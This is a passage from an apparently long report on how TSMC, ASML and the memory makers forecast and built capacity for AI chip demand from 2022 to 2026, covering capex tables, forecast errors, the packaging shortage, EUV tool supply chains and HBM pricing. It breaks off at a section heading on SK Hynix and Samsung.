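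The 100-day claim was one of several causes. In *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) argue that the episode can be understood only through the changes in technology and regulation that triggered it and made forecasting so hard. With easy credit and newly opened markets, carriers would probably have overbuilt somewhat even if they had used an accurate forecast of 100% annual growth. The false 100-day claim made it much easier to justify building a dozen networks at once.

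The same defense is weaker for turbines. Many of the surplus plants became useful, but largely because shale drilling later made gas cheap enough to displace coal. The surge in electricity demand from computing that Huber and Mills had described took more than 20 years to arrive. When it came, turbine makers remembered the last boom and were slow to add capacity.

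## TSMC's investment plans, 2022 to 2026

TSMC makes nearly all of the world's advanced AI accelerators, so its factories limit how many AI chips anyone can buy. It had better information than the fiber makers of 2000 because its customers, which included some of the richest companies in the world, shared their plans with it years in advance. Unlike Corning, which built too much fiber capacity just before the market collapsed, TSMC built too little and has been short of some kind of AI capacity since 2023.

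### What TSMC spent

TSMC's capex fell for two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, then roughly doubled in the next two.

| Year | First budget ($ billion) | Capex ($ billion) | Revenue ($ billion) | Capex as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40–44 | about 36 | 76 | 48% |
| 2023 | 32–36 | 30.5 | 69 | 44% |
| 2024 | 28–32 | 29.8 | 90 | 33% |
| 2025 | 38–42 | 40.9 | 122 | 33% |
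| 2026 (October guidance) | 52–56 | 60–64 | about 176 | 35% |

TSMC began cutting its investment budget before ChatGPT was released. It had set a record budget for 2022 during the pandemic chip shortage. Sales of phones and personal computers then slumped, chip designers had too much unsold stock, and in October 2022 TSMC cut that year's budget to about $36 billion.

By mid-2023 buyers were queuing for Nvidia's accelerators, but the slump in demand for other chips mattered more to TSMC. The company said in its *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023) that its revenue would fall by about 10% that year and that capex would be near the bottom of its range. Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, expected spending to level off over the next few years as TSMC earned returns on its earlier investments. His forecast was right for 2024, when TSMC budgeted $28–32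 billion and spent $29.8 billion.

Spending then rose quickly. According to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the company spent $40.9 billion in 2025 and planned to spend $52–56 billion in 2026. In April it told investors to expect spending toward the top of that range, and in July it raised the budget to $60–64 billion, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that in October the company raised its sales forecast again but kept the same capex budget. TSMC spent $29.5 billion in the second and third quarters of 2026 combined, about as much as in all of 2024.

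Doubling spending doesn't double capacity, though. C.C. Wei attributed the July increase first to rising demand and second to rising tool prices. Each new generation of chips also needs more expensive factories. TSMC names its generations in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer ones, and Huang said that 2-nanometer capacity costs substantially more to build than the same amount of 3-nanometer capacity.

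In July 2026, TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona, for a total of $265 billion. When analysts asked for a timetable, Wei said the schedule would depend on the market and on customers' needs. He guessed the money would pay for four or more additional factories. Because this is an undated promise rather than a budget, it is much weaker evidence than the $15.7 billion TSMC actually spent in the second quarter.

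Since 2024, TSMC's budgeted and actual capex have both stayed close to a third of revenue. In January 2026, the midpoint of its budget was $54 billion, or 34% of the revenue it expected (about $159 billion). An outsider could have guessed the budget fairly well from TSMC's sales forecast alone, without any view of AI in 2028, when most of the new capacity would start producing. The budget may still reflect such a view, since capex was a much higher share of revenue in 2022 and TSMC was free to raise that share again. But much of the increase since 2024 looks like a company reinvesting a steady share of its growing revenue, which fits the finding of Kothari and his coauthors that investment tends to follow profits.

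### Forecasts of AI revenue

TSMC has also published forecasts of its AI business, which are easier to check against results. In July 2023 it said that about 6% of its revenue came from server AI processors (the CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators that train and run AI models). It expected revenue from them to grow by close to 50% a year for five years and reach a low-teens percentage of the total.

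Those numbers don't fit together very well. Growth of 50% a year for five years would multiply AI revenue by 7.6. For the AI share to rise from 6% to only 13%, TSMC's total revenue would have to grow about 3.5-fold, or nearly 30% a year, but its long-term target was 15 to 20%. With total growth of 17.5% a year, the AI share would have reached about 20%. A rebound from a bad 2023 would explain some of the gap, but TSMC doesn't seem to have fully worked out what its own growth rate implied. Six months later, Wei kept the 50% growth forecast and raised the forecast AI share to the high teens by 2027, according to Insider Monkey's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (NYSE:TSM) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*.

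TSMC's AI business reached the level in the July 2023 forecast two years early. AI accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of TSMC's revenue in 2025, or roughly $22 billion, while the forecast implied about $9 billion for that year. The comparison isn't exact, because TSMC had changed the category from server AI processors to AI accelerators. But GPUs and similar chips make up most of both categories, so the change can't explain an error of that size. AI revenue had grown by roughly 130% a year.

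| Date of forecast | Forecast of AI revenue | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Close to 50% a year for five years; low-teens share of revenue | Share passed by 2025; 2025 revenue more than double the forecast path |
| January 2024 | About 50% a year; high-teens share by 2027 | High-teens share in 2025 |
| 2025 | Mid-40s percent a year, 2024 to 2029 | TSMC raised it in January 2026 |
| January 2026 | Mid-to-high 50s percent a year, 2024 to 2029 | Wei called growth stronger in July 2026 but gave no number |

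VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary* gives TSMC's 2025 forecast as annual growth in the mid-40s in percentage terms. This forecast was much bigger in dollars than the earlier one of 50%, because it started from a bigger base. AI accelerators made up close to 15% of revenue in 2024, or about $13 billion. At 45% a year, that becomes roughly $85 billion in 2029, whereas the July 2023 forecast had implied about $32 billion in 2028. Within about twelve months, TSMC raised the rate to the mid-to-high 50s, which increased the 2029 figure by half, to about $125 billion.

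Even that may turn out too low. When an analyst asked for an update in July 2026, Wei declined to give a number because it kept increasing. *TSMC's Quarterly Profit Hits a Record* (Zheng 2026, in Chinese) reports that high-performance computing, the segment that includes AI chips, made up 68% of sales in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $32 billion, up from $18.5 billion three quarters earlier. The segment also includes CPUs and networking chips, so its growth is only a rough guide to the growth of accelerator sales, but it would be surprising if those were growing at less than 60% a year.

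TSMC has also underestimated its total sales. In January 2024 it forecast growth in the low-to-mid 20 percent range for the year (Taipei Times, 2024), and sales grew by 30%. Its forecast for 2026 started at close to 30%, rose to slightly above 40% in July and reached 44% in October. In 2023, however, TSMC was too optimistic at first. Between April and July it lowered its forecast from a small fall in revenue to a fall of 10%. TSMC seems to be slow to recognize changes in either direction, so adding ten points to its forecasts to correct for underestimation would fail badly in a downturn.

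The error in the 2026 forecast is also odd because TSMC was already short of capacity in January and new factories could not help within the year, so it should have known what it could sell. Yet it now expects about $17 billion more revenue than it did then. Some of this came from getting more wafers out of existing lines and converting equipment for 5-nanometer chips to make 3-nanometer ones. Higher prices and a shift toward more expensive products probably account for some of the rest. One analyst on the January call estimated that TSMC's average wafer price had risen by around 20% in each of the previous two years. Upper limits on chip supply estimated from factory construction should allow for errors of this kind.

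### How Wei checks demand

In July 2023, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, explained that the company had made its first AI forecast by assuming that a certain share of data center processors would be AI processors and calculating demand from that. He said TSMC had not yet fitted the model to real data. He also warned that nobody could extrapolate the "short-term frenzy" into the long term, and that TSMC couldn't tell whether demand would hold up even in the following year.

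Liu expected cloud companies to buy AI chips at first by spending less on ordinary servers, because their budgets were fixed. He thought the budgets would grow later, when generative AI brought in revenue. The companies raised them much sooner than that. A model of how data centers divide their equipment between kinds of processor couldn't have predicted this, because the important change was in how much equipment the companies bought.

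By January 2026 Wei was relying more on direct questions. Before setting his budget, he spent months talking with customers and cloud companies, and asked them what they used AI for and whether it helped their business. One hyperscaler told him that AI had improved its social media software and brought in more users. He also looked at the cloud companies' finances and found that the companies were "very rich", richer than TSMC. He had some evidence from TSMC's own factories too, where AI had raised productivity by 1 or 2%.

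The financial check was probably the most valuable. TSMC's largest end customers could pay from their profits, unlike the indebted carriers that bought fiber in 2000. TSMC also doesn't finance buyers. When an analyst asked in July 2026 whether TSMC might start investing in its customers' customers, as some chip designers do, Wei said no.

Wei's check on electricity was less convincing. Cloud companies told him that they had planned their power supply five or six years earlier, and that he should concentrate on silicon because it was the bottleneck. But counting back from January 2026, those plans dated from 2020 or 2021, before ChatGPT, so they can't have been sized for the present boom. The people giving this answer also wanted him to build more chip factories. Wei did say that TSMC itself looked at the supply of turbines, server racks and cooling systems. In July he said it was also checking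 the buildings, locations and racks of AI data centers, to make sure that its chips would not end up in storage.

TSMC also plans for less capacity than its customers ask for in total. Wei said in July that he believed each customer was telling him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth." Honest forecasts can add up to too much because two chip designers may each expect to win the same order from a cloud company, and a foundry that builds for both will have twice the capacity that order needs. TSMC can avoid this mistake more easily than the shipowners Greenwood and Hanson studied, because it serves nearly all of the competing designers and can compare their plans with those of the cloud companies.

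Contracts also give TSMC some protection. Nvidia, for instance, has disclosed that it places noncancelable orders and pays deposits to secure supply. These terms protect TSMC on the chips ordered, but a factory needs customers for many years afterward, so TSMC still bears most of the long-run risk. TSMC reportedly also prefers to keep much of its capacity for CPUs, the general-purpose processors in every server, because demand for them is steadier. In July 2026 Wei welcomed the rising demand for CPUs from AI agents and said TSMC was allocating wafers to balance CPUs against GPUs and other accelerators. TSMC may therefore give an accelerator maker fewer wafers than the maker wants in order to spread risk, rather than because it forecasts low demand for AI.

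None of these checks produces a forecast of computing power, let alone of AI capability. In January 2026 Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs asked how many tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process) and how many gigawatts of data centers TSMC was assuming in its AI forecast. Wei had neither figure. He said that Nvidia's chips doubled or tripled in performance with each generation and that he had lost track of how much computing his wafers could support.

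### The packaging shortage

Accelerators first ran short in 2023, and Wei said in July that the problem was advanced packaging, the step that joins finished chips into one working unit. TSMC had enough wafers, but a data center cannot use an accelerator chip until it has been packaged. TSMC's main process for this is called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). It mounts an accelerator and its high-bandwidth memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon, whose dense wiring carries data between them.

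TSMC reacted quickly, planning to double CoWoS capacity in 2024, and expected the shortage to ease toward the end of that year. By January 2024 it expected advanced packaging to grow by more than 50% a year for at least three years, according to Creative Strategies' *TSMC Earnings Sets Stage for Strong 2024*. But three years after the first warning, Wei said packaging capacity was still so tight that it limited his customers' growth.

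TSMC was expanding its AI packaging as fast as it could in the same months that it trimmed its total capex. This was possible because packaging costs much less than making wafers. Packaging had taken less than 10% of capex in earlier years, and even in 2026 packaging, testing, mask making and a few smaller items together took only 10 to 20%. A strong response to AI demand in this small category therefore did not show in total capex, and a forecaster watching TSMC in 2023 would have learned more from its packaging plans.

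The packaging shortage also made new wafer factories less urgent. While packaging limited sales of accelerators, additional wafers would only have waited to be packaged. In 2023 Wei could truthfully say that TSMC had no trouble supplying AI wafers, but by January 2026 he was calling TSMC's wafer supply the whole industry's bottleneck. A new factory takes two to three years to build, so TSMC would have had to start around 2023, before wafers were scarce, to prevent that shortage.

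### Did TSMC doubt AI demand?

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, sees TSMC's flat spending after ChatGPT as a sign that the company didn't believe in the AI boom, and he blames that spending for the current shortage. He calls TSMC the brake on the boom.

Thompson also argues in Stratechery that TSMC's caution shifts risk to its customers. If TSMC builds too little, cloud companies lose the revenue they could have earned with the missing chips. This loss is harder to see because it appears in no one's accounts, but Thompson thinks it could reach hundreds of billions of dollars by the end of the decade. He expects requests for more capacity to achieve little, since TSMC has already declined to take on this risk.

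The New York Times reported in September 2024 that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told TSMC's executives it would take $7 trillion and many years to build 36 chip factories and more data centers. The executives reportedly found the idea so absurd that they began calling him a "podcasting bro."

Seven trillion dollars was about 230 times what TSMC spent in 2023, and OpenAI had nothing close to that amount. A supplier that believes in AI may still turn down a buyer who can't pay, so the episode is weak evidence of what TSMC expected. TSMC's later plans came closer to Altman's number of factories than to his budget. *TSMC Earnings Call* (Zhang, 2026, in Chinese) reports that in October 2026 Wei described plans for 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six more abroad. It also reports that analysts on average expected capex of $75 billion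 in 2027. The planned plants amount to about half of Altman's 36 factories, for a small fraction of the $7 trillion.

TSMC's own forecasts are better evidence for Thompson's view. In 2023 the company expected AI revenue to grow quickly, by 50% a year, but the actual rate was more than twice as high. Its capex was in line with the forecast, which suggests that TSMC's managers did not privately expect the growth that followed.

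Still, Thompson probably infers too much from the total. Only about 6% of TSMC's revenue came from AI in 2023. If its managers had foreseen that AI revenue would triple within a year, they would have expected about $8 billion in additional sales, only slightly more than the $7 billion in annual revenue that TSMC had just lost in the slump. Existing factories had room for much of that. A manager who believed in AI could have kept capex flat for a year, though probably not for two, so the January 2024 budget is harder to defend on these grounds than the January 2023 budget.

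Weak competition is the rival explanation, since it could have led TSMC to build too little even if it had expected the demand. As a rough example, suppose a wafer sells for 100 and costs 34 to make, which is close to TSMC's margin in late 2026, and that 20 of that cost is depreciation, which TSMC bears whether or not the machines run. If a customer who can't get a wafer goes to Samsung or Intel, TSMC loses a profit of 66. The critical ratio from the newsvendor rule is then 66/(66 + 20), or 0.77, so TSMC should build until it has a 77% chance of meeting all demand. Now suppose the customer waits a year instead, and the delay costs TSMC a tenth of the profit. The ratio falls to 6.6/(6.6 + 20), or 0.25, and TSMC would plan to run short three times out of four with the same demand forecast.

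Most customers seem to wait. Wei estimated in July 2026 that moving a design to another foundry takes about five years, because the customer has to learn the new process, make test chips and then wait for capacity.

TSMC's behavior in 2026 fits this explanation fairly well. The company no longer expresses much doubt about AI. Wei expects very strong demand until 2029 or 2030, perhaps with a dip before then, and calls the gap between demand and supply very big. TSMC held $110 billion in cash and securities at midyear, and Huang foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans. Yet Zheng reported that Wei told investors in October he couldn't say whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept asking for more. A company aiming for a 77% chance of having enough capacity should at least expect the gap to close.

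This also has innocent explanations. Wei says TSMC is building factories as fast as it can, and even if the present plan has no bottleneck, a much larger one might not be possible. He also still fears the "big disaster" that careless spending could bring. The 2026 shortage is little evidence of TSMC's current views, because it results from decisions made in 2023 and 2024. How cautious TSMC's 2026 spending was will become clear only in 2028 and 2029.

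TSMC has charged less than the market would bear during the shortage. Wei joked that he was jealous of memory makers' gross margins of around 86%, but said that TSMC would not suddenly multiply its prices because its customers had to survive. This makes the shortage harder to measure, because when a supplier rations its product, outsiders can't tell from a moderate price how much more customers would have bought.

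A forecast that was too low and the slump in phones and computers seem to explain most of TSMC's caution in 2023 and 2024. Weak competition better explains why TSMC can be convinced of AI demand in 2026 and still not expect to meet it. Its latest capex budget therefore probably understates the demand it expects.

Competition may be starting to change TSMC's plans. Wei said in July that he considers competitors every time he thinks about capacity, and in October that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others. Intel has support from the US government, Samsung has large profits from memory chips, and Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX have started a chip factory project called Terafab. TSMC raised its budget in the same year, as Thompson's argument would predict, but demand also rose, so it is hard to say how much of the increase was due to rivals. TSMC also does not act like a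 company under threat. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that people in TSMC's supply chain see it asserting its bargaining power more openly than before. TSMC has been discussing with Terafab whether it could use the project's capacity, and Wei's condition is that TSMC must run the factory.

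## ASML and the makers of chip equipment

TSMC's new factories can't print the most advanced chips until ASML delivers the EUV tools. ASML sells to every leading chipmaker, so it learns the plans of TSMC's rivals as well as TSMC's, and it learns them early because its machines take so long to build. That could let it see further ahead than TSMC. But it is also one step further from AI in the supply chain, so much of what it knows about AI demand is what chipmakers say their own customers have told them.

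### ASML's forecasts and its sales

At its investor day in November 2022, less than three weeks before the release of ChatGPT, ASML (2022) forecast sales of €30–40 billion for 2025 and €44–60 billion for 2030. Bits&Chips' *ASML hints at 60 billion euros in sales by 2030* gives ASML's earlier forecast for 2025 as €24–30 billion. ASML repeated the 2030 range at its next investor day, in November 2024, and still held to it in October 2025, according to Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q3 2025 Investor Call earnings summary*.

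| Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | 2025 sales of €24–30 billion | About €32.5 billion |
| November 2022 | 2025 sales of €30–40 billion | About €32.5 billion |
| November 2022 | Capacity for 90 standard EUV tools a year by 2025–26 | About 65 in 2026 |
| November 2022, repeated in 2024 | 2030 sales of €44–60 billion | ASML expects €44–45 billion in 2026 |
| October 2025 | 2026 sales no lower than in 2025 | ASML expects €44–45 billion |

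ASML's 2022 forecast for 2025 was good. Sales rose from €21.2 billion in 2022 to about €32.5 billion in 2025, based on the company's estimate for 2025 in MarketBeat's *ASML Q3 2025 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). But AI was not the main reason for the growth. In its 2022 investor-day slides, ASML predicted that the world would need more chips of all kinds, partly because governments wanted chip factories at home. Chinese chipmakers then bought far more than usual for two or three years, according to StatementDog's *ASML 2025 Q3 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025, in Chinese).

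ASML's forecasts for 2026 were much less accurate, although it made them only months ahead. In July 2025 its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, withdrew a forecast that sales would grow in 2026 and blamed trade disputes, according to The Edge Singapore. In October, ASML (2025) said only that it did not expect 2026 sales to be below those of 2025. Fouquet's team told analysts that AI investment would take time to turn into orders. A year later, Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reported that the company expected 2026 sales of €44–45 billion, about 37% more than in 2025. The October forecast gave only a minimum, so it wasn't strictly wrong, but nobody could have used it to prepare for 37% growth.

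ASML should therefore reach the bottom of its 2030 range four years early. In July, ASML (2026) said it would update its long-term view in June 2027. Until then, forecasters who use the official 2030 range are relying on numbers from 2022.

ASML built less EUV capacity than it had planned. It aimed to be able to make 90 standard EUV tools a year by 2025 or 2026, in addition to a newer "High-NA" model that prints finer detail, but had capacity for about 65 standard tools in 2026. Demand was part of the reason, since ASML sold fewer than 50 EUV tools in 2024 and again in 2025. Capacity for 90 would have been partly idle in those years and badly needed afterward. ASML now plans to add 30% for 2027, bringing capacity to about 85 tools, and in July it was studying another 30% for 2028, which would bring it to about 110. Fouquet said in October that planned supply would not fully meet demand in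 either year.

ASML also sells upgrades that make old machines faster, so the number of new machines doesn't strictly limit its sales or its customers' output. In the second quarter of 2026, service and upgrades brought in €2.8 billion of its €9.3 billion in sales, more than it had expected. When ASML raised the midpoint of its 2026 forecast by 16% that July, the analyst Michael Roeg wondered "where they found this much new capacity," according to *ASML raises 2026 forecast, expands capacity on AI chip demand* (2026). TSMC had got more output from its existing factories in much the same way.

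### Opposite signals in October 2024

On October 15, 2024, ASML accidentally published its quarterly results a day early. Bookings (new orders minus cancellations) were €2.63 billion (Asianet Newsable, *ASML stock rises premarket after Q3 results*), less than half of what analysts had expected. ASML also lowered the top of its 2025 sales forecast from €40 billion to €35 billion. Its shares fell about 16% that day. Two days later, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that AI demand was real and only beginning.

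TSMC and ASML were both right. TSMC's AI revenue kept growing quickly in 2025, and ASML's sales were in the middle of its reduced range. Fouquet had said that AI was strong but other chip markets were recovering slowly, and Intel and Samsung were delaying factories.

TSMC could also sell many more AI chips without buying many more machines. Suppose a chipmaker uses 5% of its wafers for AI and 50% for phones. If AI rises to 10% and phones fall to 45%, AI revenue doubles and the chipmaker needs no extra tools. TSMC's sales grew in 2024 while its capital spending stayed flat. ASML's orders depend on how much capacity its customers add, so they were weak evidence about AI while AI was a small part of chipmaking. The AI boom continued over the next year despite ASML's weak bookings.

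A single quarter's bookings are also very noisy, because one large customer can move the total by billions. ASML's bookings recovered to about €7 billion in the next quarter. In its July 2026 results, the company called its order intake "extremely strong" but gave no figure.

### Why EUV output rises slowly

Dylan Patel runs SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry. In an early 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, he explains what it takes to build more EUV tools. Each tool has four main parts, and each part has its own long chain of suppliers.

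The light source, from ASML's subsidiary Cymer in San Diego, drops tiny beads of molten tin and hits each one with a laser several times. The early hits spread the tin into the right shape, and the last makes it give off extreme ultraviolet light. Mirrors from the German company Zeiss focus the light. Each mirror has a stack of extremely thin coatings, and a small flaw in the coatings or the mirror's curve can ruin the image. Patel counts about 18 mirrors per tool, so 60 tools a year need only about 1,100, and Zeiss works more like a craft workshop than a mass producer.

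The other two parts are moving stages, one carrying the wafer and the other carrying the reticle, the plate that holds the chip's pattern. They accelerate in opposite directions at about nine times the acceleration of gravity, yet each layer of the chip has to line up with the one below to within about three nanometers. ASML assembles and tests the tool in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies the pieces to the customer and reassembles it, which takes many months.

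More spending by ASML alone would do little to raise its output. The expansion it announced in 2022 needed roughly €500 million a year of extra capex, a small sum for a company with €21 billion in sales. But Zeiss, Cymer and their suppliers also had to expand, which requires specialists who take years to train, and a delay at any one of them could hold up the whole machine. ASML's capex is therefore a poor guide to the demand it expects. Its public capacity targets are a better one because its suppliers have to plan around them.

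These suppliers have also lived through several slumps, and they have little to gain from expanding early. A chipmaker that can't get an EUV tool from ASML can't buy one elsewhere, so ASML's missed sales, like TSMC's, are mostly delayed rather than lost. Patel adds that ASML has never raised its prices by more than its machines improved, so it doesn't profit much from scarcity either. Its customers have far more at stake. Patel estimates that the EUV tools needed for a gigawatt of AI chips cost $1.2 billion, while the finished data center costs about $50 billion.

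### Does the equipment chain expect less of AI?

Patel thinks suppliers' disbelief is a large part of the problem. He says that OpenAI and Anthropic know how much computing they need, that Nvidia plans for a little less, and that each supplier further up the chain plans for less again, in some cases half. Zeiss and the others consider growth from 60 tools a year to 100 a big response to AI, whereas Patel thinks the world needs a couple of hundred. Suppliers keep telling SemiAnalysis that its forecasts are too high, and when one comes true, they say the same about the next year's.

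Slight caution compounds along a supply chain. If four companies in a row each plan for 90% of what their customer asks for, the last one plans for about 66% of the original demand. This can happen alongside the bullwhip effect, because factory planners learn not to trust orders that swing wildly.

SemiAnalysis sells supply-chain data and forecasts, so Patel has a commercial interest in promoting the idea that suppliers don't understand their own market. The slow expansion is also weak evidence of disbelief, since ASML, like TSMC, can keep its customers waiting. Suppliers' statements to SemiAnalysis are better evidence, but outsiders can't check them.

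Patel also underestimated ASML. In the interview, Patel expected about 70 new EUV tools in 2026, 80 in 2027 and 100 by 2030. A few months later, ASML was planning for about 85 in 2027 and considering about 110 in 2028. If it reaches 110 in 2028, it will pass Patel's 2030 figure two years early. By the second half of 2026, equipment makers were changing their plans faster than Patel, one of their sharpest critics, had expected, though they may have been slow to believe in AI at first.

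SemiAnalysis had doubted these companies before. In *Can You Trust Semiconductor Capital Equipment Firms?*, Patel (2022) recalled that all the equipment makers were extremely bullish in 2018, just before chipmakers cut their spending. Orders slowed, and shares of Applied Materials and Lam Research, two of the largest, fell more than 40%.

The same article lists technical mistakes by the equipment makers, some of them about their own customers. ASML showed investors a chart that put TSMC's upcoming 3-nanometer process at about 300 million transistors per square millimeter, but the real figure would be closer to 200 million. ASML also implied that lithography accounted for about 30% of spending on chipmaking machines, while SemiAnalysis counted 22%. KLA, which makes inspection tools, claimed that 10-nanometer production after three years was as large as 16-nanometer production had been at the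 same point, but TSMC had by then converted nearly all its 10-nanometer lines to newer technology. Tokyo Electron underestimated how fast the cost of a new logic factory was rising.

ASML's errors made its products look more important, so they may reflect its sales presentations more than its planning. The article's timing was also unlucky. Patel wrote it in June 2022, when falling share prices suggested that investors expected a downturn like the one in 2018. In January 2023, ASML forecast growth of more than 25% for the year, and its sales grew by about 30% while TSMC's shrank. Long order queues and Chinese buyers kept ASML's sales up during the slump.

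### What a supplier's delays reveal

Two studies from around the dot-com crash show how equipment makers treat forecasts from their customers. *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Cohen, Ho and colleagues, 2003) followed one major chipmaker and one of its largest equipment suppliers for 18 months from January 1999. The chipmaker shared "soft orders," which were nonbinding forecasts of the tools it meant to buy. It canceled 43 of the 143 soft orders and changed the delivery date of 76 of the other 100.

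The supplier needed about four and a half months to build a tool, but the chipmaker wanted delivery within three months of a firm order. To deliver on time, the supplier had to start work on a soft order and risk a cancellation. Cohen and his coauthors treated this as a newsvendor problem in which the supplier chooses a date instead of a quantity. Let T be the date it starts, N the date on which the buyer confirms or cancels, S the latest start that would still be on time, and p the chance of cancellation. The supplier picks T to minimize

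p × c × E[(N − T)⁺] + (1 − p) × {h × E[(S − T)⁺] + g × E[(T − S)⁺]}

The plus signs mean negative values count as zero. Here c is the cost per month of work on an order the buyer then cancels, h is the cost per month that a finished tool sits waiting, and g is the cost per month of delay. The researchers looked for the costs that would make the supplier's actual delivery dates sensible. With g set at 1, they found h to be about 3.0 and c about 2.1.

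Under the model's rule, these costs would lead the supplier to choose a start date that made it late about three times out of four (3.0 divided by 4.0), even if cancellation were impossible. A late tool could idle much of a factory, so the chipmaker lost far more from delay than the supplier saved. But the chipmaker paid nothing for canceling, so the supplier protected itself by starting later. In a simulation, halving the holding and cancellation costs together reduced delays by more than the two changes did separately. A buyer who wants tools sooner should therefore offer to share both costs.

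The model depends mainly on the product of the chance of cancellation and its cost, so the researchers used the actual cancellation rate of 30% to separate the two. If the supplier privately expected 60% of orders to fall through, the same behavior would imply a cancellation cost of only about 0.6 times the delay cost, instead of 2.1 times. The supplier could have delayed because it thought cancellations would be very costly or because it thought they were very likely, and the delivery dates can't show which belief it held. The study also covers only one pair of companies, and the researchers had to estimate when the supplier started each tool because it had kept no record.

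### Punishing unreliable buyers

*An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005), by the same four researchers, uses a much larger sample of 3,031 orders that one large chipmaker placed with 78 suppliers between September 1999 and July 2001. Only 53% of the soft orders became firm ones. The researchers estimated how delivery time depended on the chipmaker's recent behavior, after allowing for the tool's type and price, the requested delivery time and congestion at the supplier.

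Suppliers delivered later when the chipmaker kept changing its orders. Each month that the chipmaker moved an order's delivery date was associated with about a quarter of a month of extra delay. The chipmaker's general reputation also mattered, since suppliers were slower with a new order if it had recently moved the dates of other orders. Cancellations had a similar effect, which was much stronger in upturns, when the supplier could have given a canceled tool's production slot to another customer. In those periods, each extra percentage point of canceled orders was associated with about 1.6 more days of waiting.

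The chipmaker retaliated by canceling more of its orders with suppliers that had been late before. Terwiesch and colleagues compare this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both gain from cooperating but each punishes the other for not doing so. Moving a delivery date also disrupts a production schedule, which may explain some of the delay without any retaliation. That disruption explains less of the effect of changes to other orders.

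Fouquet said in October 2026 that some customers were interested in ordering tools for 2029 and 2030. But in the two studies, 30% and 47% of soft orders never became purchases, and buyers have even more reason to ask early when they expect a shortage. ASML is in a stronger position than the suppliers in those studies, which each depended on one dominant buyer who could cancel for free. ASML has several large customers competing for the same machines, and it can test their interest by asking for deposits.

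## Memory makers: from the cuts of 2023 to the shortage of 2026

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), along with most of the ordinary memory in phones, PCs and servers. Like TSMC, they depend on ASML's machines, but their products are almost interchangeable, and they raise prices much more freely than TSMC when supply runs short. In 2023 all three lost money on memory. In the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix's operating profit was 80% of its revenue, according to *SK Hynix's record quarter* (Hsiao, 2026).

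### Why HBM uses so much silicon

The working memory in most computers is a type of chip called DRAM. To make HBM, manufacturers stack a dozen or so DRAM chips and connect them with thousands of tiny vertical wires through the silicon, which makes the memory fast. Patel explains that an accelerator can exchange data only along its edges, which are short. A stack of the newest type, HBM4, takes up about 13 millimeters of edge and has 2,048 connections that each carry about 10 billion bits a second, or roughly 2.5 terabytes a second in total. Ordinary DRAM in the same space would carry at most about a twentieth of that, and the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data.

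HBM needs three to four times as many silicon wafers as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory, according to the asset manager Franklin Templeton. Its vertical wires and wider connections take up room that could hold memory cells. Stacking also wastes good chips, because one bad layer can spoil the whole stack. If each of 12 layers has a 98% chance of working, only 78% of stacks will work. Micron expects HBM's extra use of silicon to grow with each generation.

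AI demand therefore leaves less memory for everything else. Memory makers can also supply AI companies by selling less to other customers. Patel said in early 2026 that consumer devices still used more than half of all memory. He expected yearly smartphone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026 and to 500 or 600 million in 2027, because more expensive memory would make cheap phones unprofitable.

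Suppose AI uses 40 of 100 memory wafers. If total output grows by 10% and other buyers cut back from 60 wafers to 45, AI gets 65, an increase of 63%. A forecaster who assumes that AI's memory supply can grow only as fast as total output will set the limit too low, at least until other buyers have little left to give up.

### From losses to shortage

When the pandemic boom ended, phone and PC makers stopped buying memory and used up their stocks. Micron's revenue fell from $30.8 billion in fiscal 2022 to $15.5 billion in fiscal 2023. SK Hynix had an operating loss of about 7.7 trillion won in 2023 and cut its capex by more than half. Samsung's chip division lost about 15 trillion won, but the company kept its total capex steady at around 53 trillion won.

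Patel says that memory makers built no new fabs for three or four years because prices were low. The market recovered slowly in 2024, and prices rose sharply only in 2025. By then the companies had almost no empty cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where chipmaking machines stand, so they couldn't have used more machines.

Micron's DRAM revenue between March and May 2026 was 343% higher than a year earlier, according to Platform Aeronaut's *MU Q3 2026 Earnings*. Most of the increase came from higher prices. In that quarter alone, Micron's DRAM prices rose by more than 60%, while the amount of memory it shipped grew by a few percent. Micron expected the industry to ship only 20 to 25% more DRAM in 2026 as a whole. A forecaster who used memory revenue to measure new computing power would overestimate the growth several times over.

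Higher prices also reduce how much computing a given budget buys. *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya estimated that memory took about 35% of AI infrastructure spending and called this a "tax" on data center customers. At that share, another 50% rise in memory prices would make the same data center about 17% more expensive.

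### SK Hynix's lead over Samsung

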